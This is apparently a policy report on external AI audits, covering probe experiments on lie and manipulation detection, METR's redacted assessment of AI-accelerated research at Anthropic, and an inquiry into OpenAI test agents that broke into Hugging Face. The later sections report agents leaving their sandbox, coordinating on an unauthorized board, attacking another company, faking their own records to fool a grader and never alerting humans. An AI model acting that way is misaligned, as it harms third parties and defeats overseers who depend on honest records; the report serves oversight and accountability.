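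The fairness task measures the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Asking more questions reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 questions and a large probe, the model's yes-or-no answers alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

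In the manipulation task, the developer answers a question with the model's response to a similar question that produces the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of questions. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With access to all of these, the probe scored about 0.69, which is still not very reliable. Using more questions improved the score up to about 100 per model.

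The lie detection task was scored in the same way and used published transcripts in which the models were instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

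With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. On Mistral, more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule that set the level of access based on results from Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The results were much worse for kinds of lie that the probe had not seen in training, such as denying knowledge to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type of lie the Llama probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually lowered these scores slightly, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of the lies it was trained on. A company could truthfully report that its lie detector is nearly perfect on planted lies, and policymakers would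 still know little about how well it detects lies that arise in other ways.

### When more queries can replace access

To measure how often a model does something, an auditor can use more queries instead of deeper access. The model's answers contain the needed information, but a small sample may be unrepresentative. When 100 answers are split equally between two groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups can be about 20 percentage points either way. With 10,000 answers, it falls to about two points. An ordinary account can be enough for such an audit if the company allows that many queries.

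More queries can't replace access when the answers don't contain the information an auditor needs. A swapped answer looks like a genuine one, so an auditor who collects a thousand more still has nothing to compare them with. More queries do help with lie detection, because replies contain clues that a probe detects better with more transcripts. On average, though, seeing one hidden layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts.

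Companies have some room to negotiate over access. A developer that won't reveal its model's internal workings could offer fairness auditors a large allowance of free queries, which would expose fewer of its secrets. Auditors checking for deception would have good reason to refuse that offer and ask for access to one hidden layer, but not necessarily to all of them.

These are small, simulated audits, and their numbers should not go into a regulation. The classifiers took five inputs each and were trained on invented data. The chatbots are real open-weight models, but well behind the current leaders. To train the probes, Goyal and colleagues needed the correct verdict for thousands of examples, which an auditor of a closed model would rarely have. Their charts of the trade-offs between resources show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results.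 A better method might achieve more with the same access, though.

The finding that computing power matters little for detecting manipulation and lies is especially narrow, because "compute" here means the size of a very small probe. A government can't use the finding to estimate how much computing power it would need to test whether an AI agent can carry out a long cyberattack, because most of the computing in that test goes into running the agent.

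### What outside testers can tell policymakers

Policymakers can reasonably expect independent testers to measure how a released product behaves. With an ordinary account, a tester can find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Urdu than in English, or treats job applicants differently depending on their names. These testers have an advantage over official auditors and embedded evaluators, because a company that doesn't know who is testing can't easily give them a better-behaved version. But Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not keep their models stable or say clearly when they had changed them. By the time a ministry reads a finding, the model may behave differently, and people outside the company may be unable to repeat the test.

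Outsiders can also disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, since one documented failure is enough. Such a failure is probably the most useful evidence they can offer a regulator, but looking for one without permission is what the terms most clearly forbid.

Independent testers working under the terms of service can't show that a failure never happens. If 3,000 questions produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT was handling in 2025, that would be 2.5 million harmful answers a day. These testers also can't determine how capable a model is without its safeguards, what an unreleased model can do, or whether a model is hiding something that its answers don't reveal. Policymakers have to get that information from the company or from evaluators to whom it grants further access.

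A lack of outside reports is weak evidence that a product is safe. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Midjourney had suspended researchers more often than any other company they knew of. A legislator who saw few independent studies of Midjourney's image generator could not tell whether researchers had found no problems or had decided not to test it.

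## METR's redacted assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic

In 2026 some frontier developers began to allow embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. The most detailed public result of such access is METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI systems help build their successors, their abilities could grow faster than governments can write rules for them. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

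### Negotiating the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. In the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. He also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said its assessors should have "editorial independence".

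In private, both companies wanted a good deal of control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One added that the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because the sources were anonymous and the talks were still going on, the story is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they got.

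Another of Reuters' sources said the two sides kept arguing because the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A company can therefore promise evaluators editorial independence over their conclusions and still insist on a right to redact the facts they give in support.

Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters story. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that the company gave up any veto over their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company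 wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material on the public's behalf. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI says the assessors publish independently, but it may redact confidential information and request delays.

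These terms replaced stricter ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, was still covered by the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions.

| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator may do |
|---|---|---|
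| METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Veto, redact or delay | Publish once OpenAI approves the text |
| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Veto, or redact any part | Publish after Anthropic's review |
| METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's terms for six embedded METR staff | Require certain redactions, but not veto | Publish its conclusions |
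| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | Redact confidential information and request delays | Publish independently, within an agreed scope |

Losing the veto matters because a company can no longer suppress a damaging conclusion. But almost every relevant fact about a company's internal research is non-public, so a right to redact "any non-public information", read literally, lets the company remove nearly everything except the evaluator's conclusions.

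Gyges objects to the whole arrangement. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The last point seems the most serious for publication, because an evaluator that wants access again next year has a reason not to contest this year's redactions too strongly. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's reports in public, which gives some reassurance.

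### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw employee surveys.

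METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not run the models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of its own systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although the overall access exceeded METR's expectations.

One unusually helpful record was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders can't tell from a public launch date when a model began helping with research, which may have been long before. The internal dates let METR place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

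METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff on the project held this view, and they said it would not surprise them if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

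That interval reflects only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the higher figure could still be right for Anthropic.

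METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. As Lorica notes, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Much of their evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

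### Which conclusions a reader can check

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which matters because the cuts affected some of its conclusions more than others. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published case rests mainly on AECI and similar estimates, and notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that the restrictions keep the public from examining central data on what caused the acceleration. The table below lists what a reader can do to check each of METR's four main conclusions.

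| METR's conclusion | What a reader can see | Can the reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The benchmark trend, the interval and the results of other analyses | Largely, if Anthropic's internal scores are right |
| Growth in training compute does not explain this | METR's statement that it is confident | Probably not, since Anthropic treats compute data as sensitive |
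| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgement and its warning about uncertainty | Hardly, without the central data on causes |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration within a year | METR's conclusion | No |

Readers can check what has already happened much better than why it happened or whether it will continue, but legislators have more need to know the cause and the outlook. If a one-off improvement in training methods caused the acceleration, progress might return to its old pace, and a government could reasonably take its time. If AI assistance is the cause and nothing is about to limit it, the next law may come into force in very different conditions from those it was written for. Readers would need the evidence that Anthropic removed to tell which explanation is right.

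The data Anthropic allowed METR to publish were still valuable. Mowshowitz observes that with released models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump when Claude Mythos appeared. The data on internal models make that much harder to argue. Anthropic's safety documents had already given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, so their careful readers would have been less surprised by METR's 1.9 than most people were.

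According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to put it together. Seeing the evidence would therefore not settle the question for outsiders, but it would let them interpret the data for themselves, on a subject where competent people could easily disagree.

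### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had already seen more of Anthropic's risk reports than the public had. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous it believes its models are and why. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. For its March 2026 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR again received a fuller version than the public, with five additional passages (METR, 2026).

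Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer with extra information, agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field in the months after release.

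In the same review, METR warned that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. By November, that possibility had become METR's main finding.

According to METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, none of which the public could see in full. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, though a reader who knew that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed that it had.

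### The twofold speed-up in public and in private

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, allows an unusually direct comparison between what the company told the public and what it told an evaluator. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

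METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence wasn't false, but "not yet by a factor of 2" fits a speed-up of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97, and the difference would matter to a government. If a ministry expects to need two years to pass an AI law, a speed-up of 1.3 would bring about 2.6 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, and a speed-up of 1.97 would bring about 3.9 years' worth.

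A policymaker who read the public version would probably have concluded that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers a lot, that the company was still some distance from an important threshold, and that the question could wait until the next risk report. Early coverage gave a similar impression. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that research was significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version would have led the same policymaker to conclude that Anthropic was roughly at the threshold and might have crossed it. The sensible response would have been to ask for the measurements immediately.

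In partial defence of Anthropic, the company considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" fairly summarised what it believed. The public report also contained other signs of doubt. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written the day after publication, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. However, the report was 186 pages long, and a general loss of conviction is much harder to act on than a number.

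The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is probably why the company used a factor of two for comparison. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to reach that view anyway.

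METR's November estimate and Anthropic's August figure measure different things, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. The August figure compares research with and without AI's help, while the November one compares the recent pace of improvement with an earlier pace, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier level, which is still less than two. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

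The private wording reached the public twelve weeks after the risk report, and only because METR quoted it and Anthropic did not object. It's hard to see what a competitor could have gained in August from learning that the estimate was just under two, so the reason Anthropic gave for its November redactions seems a poor justification for this difference.

### The case for evidence transparency

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued six weeks before the assessment appeared that investigators should publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but would not have to rely on its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

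Cotra argues that people know very little about the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can audit a company's books against settled rules for what they should contain, but there are no comparable rules for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on safety tests only because it learned to pass them in training. For now, Cotra thinks an evaluator who certifies a company as safe is offering an opinion. She thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, from which people could eventually develop standards.

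Publication would help the companies themselves. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn how others approach problems such as monitoring mostly by reading public documents. Cotra often hears from researchers who study rival companies' reports but find too little detail to reproduce the work.

It would also let scientists with no stake in a company's success join the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain far less than employees from moving fast, so they might favour different trade-offs between speed and safety. They now know too little about what happens inside the companies to take much part.

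Cotra's most interesting argument is that if an evaluator, including her own employer, investigates a company and publishes only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly. Companies could then choose lenient evaluators without anyone noticing. If evaluators have to publish their evidence and methods, others can correct them. This also answers part of Gyges's complaint well, because social ties between METR and Anthropic would matter less if other people could check METR's reasoning.

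Cotra accepts that transparency is limited by evaluators' time and by companies' need for some redactions to protect their intellectual property. Even METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which she offers as a good example, did not include the prompts or code its investigators had used. But she says a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment can't interpret the causes of Anthropic's acceleration as well as she can.

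### The case for redaction

The reasons for secrecy are stronger for this assessment than for most evidence about AI risk, because METR was investigating what makes AI research go faster. Evidence detailed enough to settle that question could also show other developers which uses of AI are productive and which obstacles they can expect to overcome. Even learning that an approach had worked could save a rival months of failed experiments. People who want transparency because they fear rapid progress have reason to take this seriously, since publishing the evidence might speed up that progress and could not be undone.

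Evaluators also see more when a company can protect its secrets. METR has no legal power to demand Anthropic's training records. If it had insisted on publishing whatever it saw, Anthropic would probably have shown it much less, and policymakers might have had only the public wording from August. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report.

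Sharing a secret with more people makes a leak more likely, and evaluators are attractive targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Publication would still do far more damage than the risk of a leak.

The risk of misuse is a good reason for secrecy in some related cases. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the full details could help someone evade the monitoring before Anthropic fixed it. Misuse is less relevant to the November redactions, which Anthropic justified by saying the information could give other developers an advantage.

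Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to hide successful research methods from its rivals, even if publishing them endangered nobody. Reuters notes that the companies were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars in possible share offerings while they negotiated these terms. That justification may still be correct, but a reader can't tell from a redacted page whether concern about a race or about revenue led to a particular cut.

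Cotra and the defenders of redaction agree that evaluators should withhold some things but disagree about how much. Under the current terms, Anthropic makes that decision, although it has the most to lose from disclosure. An independent arbiter could instead read the material in confidence and rule on disputed cuts. Redactions could also expire. A research method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, which would make the case for hiding the evidence much weaker. Neither change would force Anthropic to reveal its current methods to competitors.

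### Whether it is enough to disclose a redaction

METR places a notice at the top of its reports stating what the company cut, which helps readers decide how far to rely on each report. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that they had not changed the conclusions of their October review and that Anthropic had made no redactions to it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The November notice is very different, and someone who reads all three would know to treat the evidence published in November as only part of METR's case. Without a right to disclose the cuts, METR would have had to present the limited evidence that remained as if it were the whole case.

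But readers can't learn from a notice how the missing evidence would change their minds. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make. A sceptic could point to METR's remark about multiple interpretations and suspect that the missing evidence is weak. Both readings are compatible with the notice. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove, so even a conscientious evaluator can't always explain how much is missing.

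A notice therefore works best when the cuts are small or have little to do with the conclusions. It is a poor substitute here, because METR mainly contributed its judgement of evidence that nobody else can see. Policymakers can still use METR's conclusions as the considered opinion of informed people whom the company did not pay. That opinion is worth more than Anthropic's own word, but much less than evidence that a second team could re-analyse.

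Confidential disclosure to public bodies would meet some of these objections without helping competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has already requested the unredacted version, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

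Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a committee responsible for scrutinizing AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction seems right, because the danger of accelerating rivals is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, not from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes leak and that agreeing to one request would invite others from legislatures in other countries, though White makes neither argument in the letter. Members of Parliament would also need technical help to interpret training data that METR's specialists found ambiguous, and they could not quote the evidence when explaining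 their recommendations to the public. Byrne gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide the report.

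## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and some private data before Hugging Face locked them out. OpenAI had not intended any of this. At the end of the month, it invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior.

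METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The researchers spent much less time inside OpenAI than METR's team later spent at Anthropic, but they could publish far more of what they found.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from the two reports, the companies' earlier statements and news coverage.

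| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and going online against the rules | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test, and staff on call let it continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, pauses some tests and then resumes them | OpenAI's security leaders, in part |
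| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI system | The public |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and the two companies compare notes | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public and governments |
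| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with the outside researchers | The investigators |
| 6 August | OpenAI describes earlier events at a security conference | The public, in outline |
| 26 August | Both reports appear | The public, in detail |

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders handling the July security incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent use it in May. No contract had kept the early warnings from the people at OpenAI who needed them, so better terms for outside evaluators would not have fixed the problem.

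Governments learned of the attack through several channels. Hugging Face notified law enforcement, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed. Members of Congress mostly had to rely on public statements, which gave little detail. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Five days later, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures.

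Politicians acted on this evidence anyway. Within days of OpenAI's admission, two House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to a news story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. In a letter dated 10 August and published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 House members asked the company 23 questions, including when the test began and which models it involved.

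The letter refers to "the AI agent", in the singular. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, but the outside investigators counted about 700.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Cotra, who later praised the report's transparency, was one of its writers. The three worked at OpenAI's offices during three two-day visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

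OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI also used them for other purposes
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions. All seven concern the models or the test, and none covers what OpenAI's staff did. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within that period, but the investigators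 had no mandate to judge how staff responded to them.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the test under slightly different conditions to see whether the agents would behave the same way. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems either, though they could ask for data and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

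OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It used this right more sparingly than Anthropic later did, probably because an account of agents misbehaving helps competitors less than an account of what speeds up AI research. OpenAI cut some quantities and details of how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

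### How the investigators got better records

The final analysis used a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Most of the transcripts were extremely long.

OpenAI originally planned a single visit and first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. In their first draft, dated 1 August, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial time.

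During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the records were by picking messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that most of the activity was missing, and OpenAI ran a larger check that put the coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could inspect. When they repeated the test on 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They estimate that the final set holds slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

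The agreement gave the investigators no right to demand records, but they could say in the published report how much was missing. That probably gave them some leverage, because a report based on 30% of the evidence would have looked bad for OpenAI as well. The extra data also changed the findings, since the investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. If the work had ended on 31 July as planned, neither Congress nor the public would have heard about this from them.

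### The two reports compared

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two documents cover different ground.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | The outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From April, with most detail on May to July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Agents' motive | To cheat by finding the test's answers | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
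| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contain faked entries |
| Causes in training | Training sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorized communication | Outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI's response | Lists missed signals and planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |

The outside report supplied the figures that later coverage used most. About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so.

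The investigators also corrected the first public account of the motive. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) had said the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed a grader would check how they had got them. They hoped Hugging Face's data would show how to fool this grader. OpenAI accepts much of this explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with its technical report. Someone who believed the July account might have thought that hiding the answers better would prevent another attack.

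The two reports seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI's monitors may use different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, or its statement may refer to other runs. The faked entries the investigators found were all small experiments aimed at the automated grader, not at people. Still, a regulator would want to know which explanation is correct, because one of OpenAI's main remedies is to have AI systems monitor agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has tested that claim.

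Both reports say that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but they give different figures for these tasks. The investigators cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved as intended, while OpenAI says its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right if models had earlier reached some correct answers by unintended routes. Anyone can find this discrepancy by comparing the reports, but resolving it would require OpenAI's test records.

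### Open questions and the investigators' own doubts

Neither report establishes whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said in July that its models had also used exposed credentials to access a few accounts during other evaluations. The investigators were not allowed to look into a wider pattern, or to study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not explain why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though they suspect an outside process shut them down. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signals.

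The investigators worried most about their own method. Three people could not read over a thousand enormous transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators took some time to notice. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

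Using another company's model would have avoided that particular conflict, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers might have been a compromise, though the model would probably have been less capable. An outside team could now check the analysis only if OpenAI released the transcripts or let the team in to read them.

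### Voluntary access and an accident inquiry

Speed is a strong argument for the voluntary approach. The investigators published four weeks after agreeing on terms and about six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts while its own staff were still working out what had happened. METR calls the investigation an excellent precedent, and without it the public might still not know how many agents took part.

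OpenAI chose the dates and agreed only to an investigation of a fixed set of questions. According to The Decoder's summary, METR had said a thorough inquiry would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators got most of the transcripts and interviewed some researchers, but they could not run the main model or search its training data.

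The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

The favourable reading is well supported when it comes to what the agents did, because the evidence is detailed and the investigators measured its gaps. It is poorly supported when it comes to OpenAI's conduct, because policymakers have only the company's account of why staff let the tests continue after two alerts.

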